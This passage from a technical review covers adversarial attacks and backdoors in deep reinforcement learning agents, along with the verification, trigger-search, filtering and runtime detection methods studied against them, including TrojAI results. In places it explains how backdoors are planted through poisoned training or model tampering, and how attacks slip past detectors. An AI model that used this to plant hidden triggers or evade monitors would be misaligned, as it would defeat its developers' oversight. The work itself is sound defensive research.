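Bissey and colleagues also tested how well attacks work when they are designed on a substitute agent. They used five CyberStrike agents, three trained with A2C and two with DQN, and varied how reliably hacks succeeded during training to make the agents' strategies differ. One DQN agent trained in a deterministic version of the game.

Each attack tried to make an agent take a particular action. One target was to do nothing. The other was the action with the highest value of

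(times used in lost games) − (times used in won games)

The team counted an attack as transferred if it changed the second agent's action at all, and as target-transferred if it produced the intended action. Transfer depended much more on the agent under attack than on the agent the team designed the attack on, especially for A2C.

Attacks meant to trigger a specific action had very different results on DQN and A2C agents. When attacks were designed on the same DQN agent they targeted, one agent took the intended action 45.8% of the time and the other 2.3%. Neither ever took it when the attack was designed on another agent, including the other DQN agent. A2C agents rarely took the intended action, but they did so about as often when the attack was designed on another A2C agent as when it was designed on their own network.

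The team suggests that A2C agents may be more vulnerable than DQN agents to transferred attacks. Alternatively, the A2C agents may respond to almost any disturbance in much the same way, whatever its source. A comparison with random changes would help to distinguish these explanations, but the team does not report one. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) includes such a comparison for robot policies that learned by imitating demonstrations. In a simple lifting task, attacks transferred between training methods caused relatively small drops in success.

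Five agents in one game are too few to show which algorithm is safer in general. Huang and colleagues found DQN the easiest to mislead in Atari games. The CyberStrike results do show, however, that a developer who tests an agent only with attacks designed on a substitute could conclude that the agent is impossible to steer, when an attacker with its weights could steer it nearly half the time.

### Checking a whole region of inputs

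An attack the developer didn't simulate may still work, no matter how many others they tried. Formal verification addresses this by covering every input in a chosen region. The developer specifies the region and an output that must never occur there, and the verifier either proves that no input in the region produces that output or finds one that does.

An agent's developer would also like to know what share of the input region is unsafe. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) call this share the Adversarial Rate. It runs from 0%, where every input is safe, to 100%. They compute it with ProVe, a tool that some of them developed earlier.

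For example, suppose the toy agent from the first section should always move up while x and y both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. It moves up when 0.6x − 0.5y is positive. In this square, the expression ranges from −0.06, at x = 0.4 and y = 0.6, to 0.16, at x = 0.6 and y = 0.4, so only some of the inputs are safe.

ProVe would split the square at x = 0.5. In the right half, the expression is at least 0.30 − 0.30 = 0, so that half is safe apart from a tie at one corner. The left half contains both safe and unsafe points, so ProVe would split it again and continue until each piece is entirely safe, entirely unsafe or too small to matter. The unsafe pieces fill a triangle of area ½ × 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.006. The square's area is 0.04, so the Adversarial Rate is 15%.

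In a real network, the verifier passes the range of inputs through one layer after another, and the output range it computes is usually too wide. Suppose two neurons both copy an input between 0 and 1, and the next neuron subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but a verifier that keeps only the range of each neuron gets −1 to 1 because it doesn't track that the two are equal. Splitting the input range into smaller pieces also reduces this error.

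Corsi and colleagues first tried this on Jumping World, a grid where an agent must reach a target without hitting obstacles. The agent has sensors for obstacles on each side and receives its position with random noise. An output is unsafe if it moves the agent towards an obstacle that the sensors have detected. The researchers tested 25 versions of the agent, from five training runs, for about 120,000 actions each, and saw no collisions. ProVe still found adversarial inputs in every run, with average rates between 0.05% and 0.09%. When the agents started near those inputs, they collided in 1.1% to 2.1% of cases.

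These figures also show that the Adversarial Rate differs from the probability of an accident. If 120,000 test inputs had been spread evenly over a region with a rate of 0.09%, about 108 of them would have been adversarial. But the agents had no collisions, probably because they seldom visited the dangerous parts of the region. An attacker who can alter observations could feed the agent inputs from those parts directly.

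The researchers also drew heat maps of the rate in each grid cell. Agents with the same training setup and similar success had very different maps, and the dangerous areas moved during training. For one agent, the rate in the bottom-left cell fell from 0.057 to zero within 40 training updates, while the rate in a cell near the upper right rose from 0.003 to 0.026. A developer who retrains an agent to repair one area should therefore verify the whole region again.

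A harder test used a simulated TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot that navigates using 15 distance readings and the direction and distance to its target. The table gives the results for five agents trained with PPO.

| Agent | Collisions in ordinary tests | Adversarial Rate | Collisions near its own adversarial inputs | Collisions near agent 0's adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1.4% | 23% | 23% |
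| 1 | 1% | 1.9% | 17% | 2% |
| 2 | 2% | 2.8% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.1% | 20% | 3% |
| 4 | 1% | 0.8% | 19% | 1% |

Every agent collided far more often near its own adversarial inputs than in ordinary tests. But the rate is a poor predictor of which agent is in most danger. Agent 2's rate is more than three times that of agent 4, which has the lowest, yet their collision figures are close, at 21% and 19%. Among four agents trained with another algorithm, TD3, those with higher rates did collide more.

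The last column is compatible with the many attacks that transfer between agents, because the tests differ. An attacker who transfers a perturbation adds the same change to whatever the second agent observes, whereas Corsi and colleagues started the other agents near inputs that were dangerous for agent 0. Those inputs were not dangerous for the other agents, so we can learn little about one agent by verifying another, even if the two differ only in their random starting weights.

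Larger networks had higher rates. In the robot task, the average rose from 1.69% for networks with two layers of 32 neurons to 4.59% for those with six layers of 256. This increase is clear only for the largest size, because each average covers four agents and the rates for the other sizes vary widely. The researchers suggest preferring small networks when safety is critical.

Verification becomes much harder as networks grow. Deciding whether a network has any unsafe input is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and measuring how much of the region is unsafe is harder still. Splitting each of the robot's 17 inputs once gives 2¹⁷ = 131,072 pieces. Doing the same with a Pong observation gives 2²⁸²²⁴, too many for any program to check. Verifiers use shortcuts, but these don't remove the problem. ProVe has a faster version that estimates the rate by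 sampling, but the estimate is poor when the rate is below about 1%. All the Jumping World rates were that low, so the researchers went back to the slower, exact method.

### What a proof leaves out and a simulation measures

A proof covers every input in its region, including those from attacks nobody has thought of, but it usually concerns a single decision. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still fail because small errors add up. For example, a verifier might prove that no false reading within some limit can push a robot more than 2 cm off course in one step. An attacker who pushes it 2 cm at every step could still move it 2 m off course in 100 steps. Only three of the tools in their comparison cover more than one step, and multi-step methods tend to become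 less precise as the number of steps grows.

A proof about one step can't show whether a wrong move loses the game. A simulation can, because it runs to the end of the episode, but it covers only the attacks it tries, so even a thousand harmless runs don't rule out a successful attack. Corsi and colleagues combined the two methods by using verification to find adversarial inputs and then running the agents from points near them. A developer could go further and use the inputs found by a verifier as attacks in the MITRE framework to measure their effect on the property that matters. The simulation would also have to check that an attacker could produce those inputs during a normal episode.

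### What single attacks in a simulator leave out

Bissey and colleagues simulated one attack per episode because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of attacks. In a 20-step episode with 100 inputs, there are 2,000 ways to change one input at one step, 1.9 million ways to make two such changes at different steps, and 1.14 billion ways to make three. Two changes that are harmless separately may together make the agent lose the game, if the first leads it into a position where the second is dangerous.

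Gross and colleagues used model checking to show how much this can matter. Model checking calculates probabilities from a complete description of the environment instead of estimating them from sample runs. Their program follows the policy through every state it can reach and attacks it at each one. It can use FGSM on a single input or consider every allowed change to that input. The second option finds the most damage that any sequence of such changes could do. The table shows how much each attack raised the probability of the unwanted event. An increase of 1.00 means the event went from impossible to certain.

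| Environment and unwanted event | Input attacked | Worst possible sequence | FGSM on that input | FGSM on all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi drives around forever with a passenger | Whether the job is done | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger | Fuel level | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Trading agent goes bankrupt | Selling price | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Power grid has a blackout | Non-renewable supply | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.98 |

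In the trading example, a developer who tested only FGSM on the selling price would have measured a tenth of the possible damage. Attacking all inputs at once was not a reliable test either. The taxi must do some things right, such as picking up a passenger, before it can run out of fuel with one on board, and an attack that disrupts every decision may prevent it from doing them.

The method requires an exact model of the environment, and it runs out of memory when there are too many states. The taxi in this example had at most ten units of fuel and two jobs to do. For larger environments, Zhang and colleagues instead attack every frame, half of the episode or occasional frames. This tests repeated attacks without trying every combination, so it can miss the worst sequence, but it shows whether an agent recovers once the attack stops.

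A test that changes single numbers may also overestimate how precisely an attacker could manipulate real sensors and underestimate how long the false information would last. The CyberStrike attack edits one entry in the agent's description of the network for one step. On a real network, the attacker would probably have to fake the traffic the agent uses to infer that entry. This might alter several entries and keep them wrong until the agent looked again. On a robot, an object placed in front of a distance sensor usually affects neighbouring readings as well.

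The simulator may also be wrong. In *The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) identify 11 common methodological mistakes and warn that moving an agent from a laboratory simulation to a particular network can cause many problems. Such networks change over time, and the agent sees only part of them. CyberStrike's published setup uses a single arrangement of red machines, so the agents may have partly memorized it, and the most damaging entry could be different on another network. A developer can check this by repeating the ranking with several layouts and hack success rates, then give priority to the inputs that stay near the top. A robot's developer could then repeat the most damaging attacks on the physical machine at low speed. Corsi and colleagues chose their robot task partly because the trained network can run directly on a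 real TurtleBot, but they measured the collision rates near adversarial inputs in simulation.

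## Finding backdoors in a trained agent

A backdoor is harmful behaviour that somebody has planted in an agent's policy, and the cue that sets it off is called a trigger. A trigger can be a patch on the screen, a rare arrangement of ordinary objects, or a series of moves by an opponent. Simulating attacks on the agent's observations won't reveal a backdoor unless the simulation happens to include its trigger.

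### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

An attacker with access to training can put the trigger into some of the agent's experience and reward the harmful action whenever the trigger appears. *TrojDRL* (2019), which claims the first such attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents, needed to alter only a tiny fraction of the inputs and their rewards. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) covers backdoors added by tampering with a finished model, which even flawless training records would not reveal.

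A successful backdoor has both a high clean return (the average return in episodes without the trigger) and a high attack success rate (the share of triggered episodes in which the agent does what the attacker intended). Ordinary tests measure only the clean return. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, trained two agents to cross a grid without stepping into lava. One had a backdoor that made it walk into the lava when five lava squares formed a cross. Over 1,000 episodes without the cross, both agents succeeded about 95% of the time.

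Running more ordinary tests may not reveal a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes agents whose triggers included colour patterns on nine wall squares, each apparently with five possible colours. If the colours are random, a given pattern appears on average once in 5⁹ = 1,953,125 episodes. A developer who ran 100,000 episodes would have a 95% chance of never seeing it.

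### Searching for the trigger

A developer can instead search for a cue that makes the agent's return drop sharply. Guo, Li and colleagues designed such a search for two-player games to find the kind of backdoor introduced in *BACKDOORL* (2021). An agent with this backdoor normally plays to win, but a particular series of moves by its opponent makes it try to lose as fast as possible.

*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) trains a new opponent to discover the moves that trigger a backdoor. The defender must be able to run the suspect agent in a simulator and read its rewards, but doesn't need its weights or training data. The opponent acts for 10 steps in games between humanoid robots, or 40 in a race between four-legged "ants", and receives the negative of the suspect agent's reward at each step. It then stands still for 50 steps while the program adds up the suspect agent's reward.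 It waits because a triggered agent takes a while to fail and keeps failing even when its opponent does nothing.

In the humanoid games, the search succeeds if the suspect agent falls over. In the ant race, the program compares the agent's loss with a threshold:

loss = −(sum of the agent's rewards during the wait)

threshold = median + 4 × 1.4826 × MAD

The median comes from the losses in 500 runs against an inactive opponent, and the MAD is the median distance of those losses from that median. Suppose the median loss is −20, because the agent normally earns 20 during the wait, and the MAD is 5. The threshold is then −20 + 29.7 = 9.7, and the program reports a trigger only if the agent's rewards add up to −9.7 or less. The opponent trains for up to 2,500 iterations, with a bonus of 1,000 for success and a penalty of 1,000 for failure. Guo and colleagues repeat the search with different random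 seeds, because a trigger may work only from some starting positions.

The tests covered 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each of four games: the ant race, a humanoid race, sumo, and a game in which one humanoid tries to stop another from reaching a line. Searching with several seeds identified every backdoored agent and found no triggers in the clean ones. But single searches often failed, with success rates within 2,000 iterations as low as 11.6% for ants and 36.6% for humanoids.

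In another test, three seeds were enough to catch every backdoor. This is hard to reconcile with the lowest success rate, 11.6%. At that rate, three independent searches would catch a backdoor only 31% of the time, and a 99% chance would take 38 searches. The three-seed test probably used backdoors that were easier to find, so a developer should plan for many more seeds. Guo and colleagues report that 2,500 iterations took about six hours per agent on one graphics card.

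The search produced no false alarms among 50 clean agents, which is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6% of agents. In three of the four games, the clean agents had simpler networks without memory, while the backdoored ones had recurrent networks. A clean agent with memory might behave differently under the search. Sumo was also an easy test, because almost any unusual move set off the backdoored agents.

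A losing sequence doesn't prove that anybody planted a backdoor, because clean agents can also have weaknesses that an adversarial policy exploits. A developer would want to repair either kind of flaw, but Guo and colleagues ran further tests to distinguish them and concluded that the triggers they recovered weren't natural weaknesses.

The moves found by the search can differ from the attacker's. After the automatic search had found the backdoors, Guo and colleagues drew t-SNE plots of both sets of moves, which helped explain the results. The recovered moves stood well apart from ordinary ones. In the ant race, however, the attacker's real trigger lay on the border between the recovered and ordinary moves, where a person looking for odd moves could easily have overlooked it.

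BIRD, a method from 2023, also reconstructs a trigger and then retrains the agent to ignore it. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reports that Breakout agents repaired with BIRD averaged 478 points without the trigger and 404 with it. The original agent averaged 445 without the trigger. These averages differ by less than the scores varied between episodes (about 140 points or more), so BIRD seems to have preserved most of the agent's skill. The figures measure repair and don't give a detection or false-alarm rate. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) searches for triggers with Monte Carlo planning, which simulates many possible sequences of moves.

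### Watching the neurons

Vyas and colleagues looked for signs of the trigger inside the network. Their method requires the agent's weights and a clean environment, but no examples of the trigger. They recorded the activations of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes and set a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. In the best version, the limits excluded the lowest 2% and the highest 2% of recorded values. The detector counts activations outside the limits and raises an alarm if there are too many. Without a trigger, about 2.6 of the 64 activations would fall outside the limits on average, so a trigger must produce clearly more than that to be detected.

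This version detected 92% of the episodes with a trigger and raised a false alarm in 3% of those without one. Vyas and colleagues chose it from 720 combinations of nine sets of limits and 80 alarm thresholds, apparently using the same episodes on which they report its performance. A defender who has never seen the trigger can't choose the best combination this way, so the figures are probably optimistic. Even if they are accurate, false alarms would outnumber correct ones if triggers were rare. With ten triggered episodes in 10,000, the detector would raise about nine correct alarms and 300 false ones.

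The team also drew heat maps of the neurons' average activations. The maps for scenes with the lava cross looked different from those with the goal in view, and a statistical test confirmed differences in many neurons. This helped the researchers decide that a detector was worth building. But a network would probably respond differently to lava and to a goal even without a backdoor. Vyas and colleagues had trained a clean agent but don't report repeating the comparison on it. The detector may therefore respond to unusual scenes in general. A defender also couldn't draw the same heat map without already knowing the trigger.

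The experiment covered one backdoored agent with one kind of trigger. Because the detector reacts only when the trigger appears, it can stop a triggered agent during use but can't show before deployment that an agent has no backdoor.

### Filtering the trigger out

A defender can also try to remove the trigger from each observation before the agent receives it. Bharti and colleagues proposed such a filter in 2022, and Vyas and colleagues later tested it. The filter requires a set of clean observations, but not retraining or access to the agent's weights.

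The filter first finds the directions in which clean observations vary most. The top d directions, written u₁ to u_d, span what Bharti and colleagues call the safe subspace. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024), which designs an attack under the same assumptions, gives a projection that amounts to

filtered observation = Σ (uᵢ · s) uᵢ, for i = 1 to d

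where s is the observation, measured from the clean average. Everything outside the safe subspace disappears. Suppose an agent observes two numbers that are always equal in clean data. The only safe direction is (0.707, 0.707). If a trigger changes (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4), the filter restores (0.5, 0.5) and the trigger is gone. If the trigger changes it to (0.6, 0.6), the filter leaves it alone, because the two numbers are still equal.

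The Breakout experiment by Vyas and colleagues shows this weakness on a real agent. The filter removed a white 3-by-3 square in the corner of the screen, and the agent recovered its performance. But the filter failed against a trigger that looked like a missing brick. Bricks go missing in Breakout, so the change lay within the safe subspace, although the game's rules made this particular gap practically impossible. Changing the number of directions made little difference. The computation also took several days, longer than training the agent.

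*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies a similar filter to agents that manage mobile networks and reports 100% recovery, even with eight clean observations. Eight observations can span at most eight directions, so this setting must be far simpler than an Atari screen. More importantly, the paper assumes that the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace, so its result doesn't apply to triggers like the missing brick.

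Neither test gives a detection or false-alarm rate, because the filter changes the observation without deciding whether an attack is under way. A developer should at least measure how much the filter lowers the clean return, since that loss occurs even when there is no backdoor.

### The TrojAI competitions

The largest tests of backdoor detection come from TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community that began in 2019. Research teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on agents the teams had never seen. The organizers wanted automated detectors, so they kept people from examining those agents, and visual inspection did not contribute to the scores.

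Four rounds used reinforcement learning agents. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector assigns a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen backdoored agent than to a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Round | Trigger | Hidden test agents | Mean AUC of the better detectors | AUC from weight statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
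| LavaWorld, 2023 | All numbers in the observation rescaled or shifted | 238 | Not given | 0.99 |
| Randomized LavaWorld, 2023 | Five lava squares in a cross | 296 | 0.989 | 0.95 |
| Colorful Memory, 2024 | A pattern of wall colours | 48 | 0.947 | Not given |
| Safety Gymnasium, 2024 | Other objects flank or follow the agent | 80 | 0.950 | Not given |

The last column shows how well a detector performs without running the agent. The detector computes simple statistics for each layer's weights, such as the mean, the largest value and the spread, and feeds them to a classifier trained on agents labelled clean or backdoored. Checking all the agents in the Randomized LavaWorld round took 1,002 seconds.

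These are strong results, but Reese and colleagues averaged only over detectors that met a minimum standard, so the typical submission may have been worse. An AUC also doesn't give a false-alarm rate, which depends on how high a score the user requires before rejecting an agent. The averages also hide some failures, such as a backdoored agent in Colorful Memory that fooled 12 of the 17 detectors counted. Detectors were right about 85% of the time on agents with high clean returns and 95% on the others, though only eight agents were in the lower group. If that pattern holds more widely, detectors will do worst on the backdoored agents that buyers would most want.

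The detectors also had labelled examples that someone buying a single driving agent would rarely have. In each round, the organizers released between 48 and 238 labelled agents trained for the same task, and roughly half of the models across the programme had backdoors. Vyas and colleagues reasonably consider training such a collection too expensive for most users, and even a developer who could afford it would have to guess what kind of backdoor to plant. Reese and colleagues found that methods developed for one type of AI often failed on another without considerable extra work.

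### When a search finds nothing

When a search finds no trigger, a backdoor becomes less likely, and how much less depends on how often the search detects backdoors that exist. Suppose one in ten of a supplier's agents has a backdoor, and a search detects 80% of the backdoored agents with no false alarms. Of 100 agents, ten have backdoors and the search misses two. Those two pass along with the 90 clean agents, so an agent that passes has a 2 in 92, or 2.2%, chance of having a backdoor.

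The 80% in this example applies only to the kinds of backdoor used to test the search. PolicyCleanse relies on the agent failing soon after the trigger, so it had more trouble finding backdoors that made the agent stand still or act at random, which caused failure less reliably. A trading agent that accepts slightly worse prices after a trigger might never cross the threshold. The search also tries only opponents' moves, so it could miss a trigger such as a painted sign. Formal verification doesn't require guessing the trigger, but it doesn't scale to observations as large as an Atari screen.

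Reese and colleagues state that a detector can always miss a backdoor. They recommend checking where a model came from and monitoring it in use, as well as testing it. A developer who reports that an agent passed a backdoor test should therefore name the triggers tested, the number of seeds, and how large a drop in return would have counted as a failure.

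## Detecting an attack while the agent runs

A detector for a deployed agent has to classify each step as it happens. It can't replay the episode, and it usually has no clean copy of the observation to compare with the one the agent received. Researchers have therefore looked for side effects of an attack in the explanation of a decision, the sequence of actions, the difference between a predicted image and the received one, or the network's response to further small changes.

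### Alarms based on explanations

A program can raise an alarm by using numbers much like those in a saliency map. One such measure is the SHAP value (short for Shapley additive explanations), which gives each input a share of the network's output. For input i, it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The network has n inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term f(S) is the expected output when the inputs in S have their current values and the rest vary as they do in a set of background observations. The formula gives the average change in output when input i is set to its current value, taken over every order in which the inputs could be set. Suppose a drone brakes only when two sensors both detect an obstacle, and the background contains no obstacles. Whichever sensor is set second causes the whole change, and each comes second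 in half the orders, so each gets a SHAP value of half the braking force.

The toy agent from the first section has a preference for up of 0.6x − 0.5y. Suppose x and y both average 0.4 in the background, so the average preference is 0.04. At the observation (0.5, 0.5), x has a SHAP value of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and y has −0.5 × 0.1 = −0.05. Their sum, 0.01, is the difference between the current preference of 0.05 and the average. The attack that shifts the observation to (0.45, 0.55) changes the two values to 0.03 and −0.075. A detector can learn to recognize shifts like this, although for such a simple agent a clean observation of (0.45, 0.55) would produce the same values.

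*Efficient adversarial attacks detection for deep reinforcement learning-based autonomous planetary landing GNC* (Wang and Aouf, 2024) applies SHAP values to a simulated Mars lander. It builds on a study by Hickling, Aouf and Spencer, in which a simulated quadcopter flew past obstacles to a goal 20 metres away. The quadcopter's agent received depth images and chose a forward speed and a turning rate. The attacker altered the images with repeated FGSM steps, in bursts of five time steps.

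Under attack, the share of flights that completed the course fell from 97% to 35%. Part of that drop occurred because the researchers switched off, for the attacked flights only, an extra layer of software that pushed the drone away from known obstacles. Without that layer, the unattacked drone completed 80% of its flights, so 80% to 35% is the fairer comparison.

Their first detector used a convolutional neural network, a type designed for images. It took heat maps of the SHAP values for the five most recent steps and produced a score between 0 and 1, with scores above 0.5 counted as attacks. It correctly classified about 80% of 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked observations. However, the SHAP values took at least 13 seconds to compute at every step, while the agent needed about 0.05 seconds to choose an action, so the flight would end before the detector had checked more than a step or two.

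The second detector was fast enough to use in flight. Hickling and colleagues explained the agent's decision in terms of 48 numbers from a middle layer of its network, instead of 163,840 pixel values. Computing these SHAP values took 0.019 seconds. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which processes sequences, then used the values from ten successive steps to detect attacks. It took 0.001 seconds and was right about 90% of the time.

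Some of the errors may matter little. Even the strongest attacks changed the drone's decision by a third or more in only 61% of cases, and the researchers suspect that their first detector missed attacks that had barely any effect. But accuracy on equal numbers of clean and attacked observations doesn't measure how often a detector would interrupt a normal flight. If the LSTM were equally accurate on both kinds, it would raise a false alarm on one clean step in ten.

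Wang and Aouf tested their detector while the agent was landing. Their agent controlled the thrust in three directions using only camera images of 24 by 24 pixels, and it landed successfully in all 300 tests without an attack. For each thrust direction, they computed SHAP values for 16 numbers inside the network. They trained an LSTM on 30,000 clean and 30,000 attacked examples. In the final tests, FGSM attacks began at a random step and continued for 30 steps or until touchdown. They ran 30 landings at each attack strength.

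| Largest change per pixel, out of 255 | Successful landings | Detector accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 40% | 98.94% |
| 10 | 20% | 99.39% |
| 15 | 3.33% | 99.76% |
| 20 | 0% | 99.64% |

The detector did worst on the weakest attack, which was also the only one that never spoiled a landing. This is useful because a developer would rather miss a harmless attack than a dangerous one. However, the accuracy figures don't separate missed attacks from false alarms. The detector was also trained on the same kind of attack at the same five strengths, so the results are little evidence of how it would handle a different attack.

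Both studies appeared before Wu and colleagues' 2025 survey, and both use explanations directly to warn of attacks. They are evidence against the survey's suggestion that poor explanations leave agents unable to detect threats, but that evidence covers only simulations and attacks the detectors were trained to recognize.

### Alarms based on the sequence of actions

A detector can also ignore the observations and check whether the agent's actions follow their usual pattern. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021) built such a detector, the Action Distribution Divergence Detector (AD3). Wu and colleagues describe AD3 as less sensitive to intermittent attacks.

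AD3 first records how often each action follows each other action in clean episodes. During deployment, it keeps the same statistics for the current episode and measures how far they have moved from the recorded ones. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the actions that follow one particular action, it can take the form

KL = Σ p(a) ln [ p(a) / q(a) ]

where p(a) is the share of action a in the current episode and q(a) is its share in the clean recordings. Suppose a Pong agent that has just moved up normally moves up again 90% of the time and moves down 10% of the time. If the shares in the current episode are 85% and 15%, the divergence is only 0.012. If an attack changes them to 60% and 40%, it is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.311.

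In Pong, Tekgul and colleagues used 12 clean episodes to learn the pattern and another 24 to set the threshold, which was the highest divergence in those 24. AD3 ignored the first 400 steps of each new episode because statistics from only a few actions are unstable. It then raised an alarm if the divergence was above the threshold for enough of a 200-step window, apparently at least 90%. If so, no alarm could come before about step 580.

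The tests covered agents trained with DQN, A2C and PPO on three games. Five attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.01. They included universal perturbations, which an attacker computes in advance and reuses throughout the episode. AD3 caught every attack on Pong without a false alarm. In Freeway it raised no false alarms in any of the 15 combinations of agent and attack, but it missed some attacked episodes in three. For one attack on the PPO agent, it caught only half of the attacked episodes. The attacks in these three combinations changed as few as 20% to 30% of the actions in some episodes, so the action statistics stayed close to normal.

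In Breakout, attacked episodes could end after 112 steps, which gave AD3 very little time to collect statistics. For the DQN agent, AD3 detected four of the five attacks every time, but only about 70% of its alarms were correct. If the test contained as many clean episodes as attacked ones, AD3 raised false alarms in roughly four out of ten clean episodes. Against the fifth attack, it detected 20% of the attacked episodes, and only 20% of its alarms were correct.

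Each result comes from ten episodes, and the team chose AD3's settings by trying many combinations and keeping the best. Even with no false alarms in ten clean episodes, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 26% of episodes. AD3's main limitation is that it works only against an attacker who interferes throughout the episode. Tekgul and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could interfere less often or only lure the agent into a chosen state.

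### Comparing the received image with a prediction

Someone who has watched a few seconds of Pong can guess where the ball will be in the next image. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, trained a network to make this kind of prediction. It receives several earlier images and the agent's actions, and predicts the current image x̂ₜ. The detector then gives both the predicted image and the received image xₜ to the agent's policy and compares the resulting action probabilities:

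D = Σ | π(a | x̂ₜ) − π(a | xₜ) |

The detector compares the action probabilities the policy gives for the predicted image with those it gives for the received image. It adds up the absolute differences to get D, and raises an alarm if D exceeds a threshold. For example, if the predicted image gives probabilities of 0.85 for up, 0.10 for down and 0.05 for staying still, and the received image gives 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, D is 0.10. If an attacker has changed the received image so that the policy gives 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, D is 1.5, close to the maximum of 2. Because the detector compares the policy's responses rather than the pixels, it tolerates small mistakes in the prediction that wouldn't affect the agent's choice.

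The detector needs no examples of attacks, but its image predictor trained on a million frames for each of five Atari games. Lin, Liu and colleagues used three methods to attack a randomly chosen half of the steps, and their detector outperformed three detectors designed for image classifiers. They published the results as curves, which later summaries report differently. Wang and Aouf put the accuracy at 60% to 100%, while Hickling, Aouf and Spencer put the detection rate at over 99%. The original experiment tested detection only of attacks that changed the agent's action, whereas the drone study also included ineffective ones, so the two studies' figures aren't comparable.

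After an alarm, the agent can ignore the received image and act on the predicted one. In the original tests, this preserved much of the agent's performance even when a large share of the steps were attacked. The previous images may also be perturbed, but Lin, Liu and colleagues argued that these perturbations would hardly affect the predictor because the attacker had designed them to fool the policy.

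A retest by Tekgul and colleagues casts doubt on that argument. They built their own version of the defence for Pong, where the score runs from −21 to 21. It restored the agent's score to 21 under FGSM, but the agent averaged only 0.7 and 0.4 under two universal perturbations and lost every point under a third. This may be because a predictor copies much of each image from the previous ones. If they all contain the same perturbation, the predictor may copy that too, and the predicted and received images would then mislead the policy in the same way. The poor result might also come from differences between the two implementations.

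The method works best where a network can learn to predict images accurately. It may suit a camera over a factory robot, but Lin, Liu and colleagues warn that it would be hard to extend to outdoor scenes because they vary so much. They also assumed that the attacker doesn't know about the detector.

### Curvature around an observation

The fourth signal comes from how an attacker finds a perturbation. Most attacks search near the true observation for a point where the network strongly prefers a wrong action. In *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023) reasoned that this search should be detectable from the curvature of the network's loss.

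The loss for an observation s is J(s) = −ln π(a* | s), where a* is the action the agent currently prefers. It rises as the agent becomes less confident in that action. An attacker searches near the true observation for one where the loss for a chosen wrong action is low. If the search ends at a local minimum, the loss can't curve steeply downwards in any direction, because otherwise the attacker could lower it by moving a little further. Clean observations don't come from such a search, so the loss around them may curve downwards more strongly.

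Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen prove a version of this. If the attacker minimizes the loss plus a penalty for distance from the true observation, and the penalty's curvature never exceeds c, then at a local minimum of this sum the curvature of the loss is at least −c in every direction. They acknowledge that real attacks break the proof's assumption, since some minimize a different quantity and others stop before reaching a minimum.

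Calculating the curvature in every direction would take far too long for an image. The detector measures it in only one, by taking a small step η based on the signs of the gradient and comparing the actual loss there with a straight-line prediction:

ℒ(s) = J(s + η) − [ J(s) + ∇ₛJ(s) · η ]

Suppose the straight line predicts a loss of 0.25 and the actual loss is 0.22. The difference, ℒ, is −0.03, so the loss curves downwards. The developer records ℒ during a clean run and calculates its mean and standard deviation. If the mean is −0.03, the standard deviation is 0.01 and the threshold is three standard deviations, an observation with ℒ = 0.005 raises an alarm because it is 3.5 standard deviations from the mean.

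Each check takes one gradient computation and two evaluations of the policy, so it's much cheaper than predicting an image. It needs no attack examples, but it does need access to the agent's weights. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested it on Atari games against six attacks, including FGSM, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, and report that it was effective. They also tested attackers who knew about the method, a harder test that the next section takes up. (They call their study the first on detecting such manipulation of deep reinforcement learning agents, but Lin, Liu and colleagues had published theirs six years earlier.)

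The method depends on the attacker having searched for a point where the network fails. An attacker who fools a robot by placing a real object in front of its sensor may not have done this search, and the resulting observation might not have unusual curvature.

### Two detectors from 2026

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) is a backdoor detector that checks each step without access to the agent's weights. It learns what the agent normally does and raises an alarm when the agent does something unfamiliar, whereas the backdoor searches in the previous section try to find the trigger in advance.

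It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and a variance, which expresses how uncertain the prediction is. The variance is low near examples the model has seen and high far from them. In a simple version, suppose the model has seen n examples at one point, and a new example lies at distance d from it. With a common choice of settings, the variance is

variance = 1 − n exp(−d²) / (n + 0.1)

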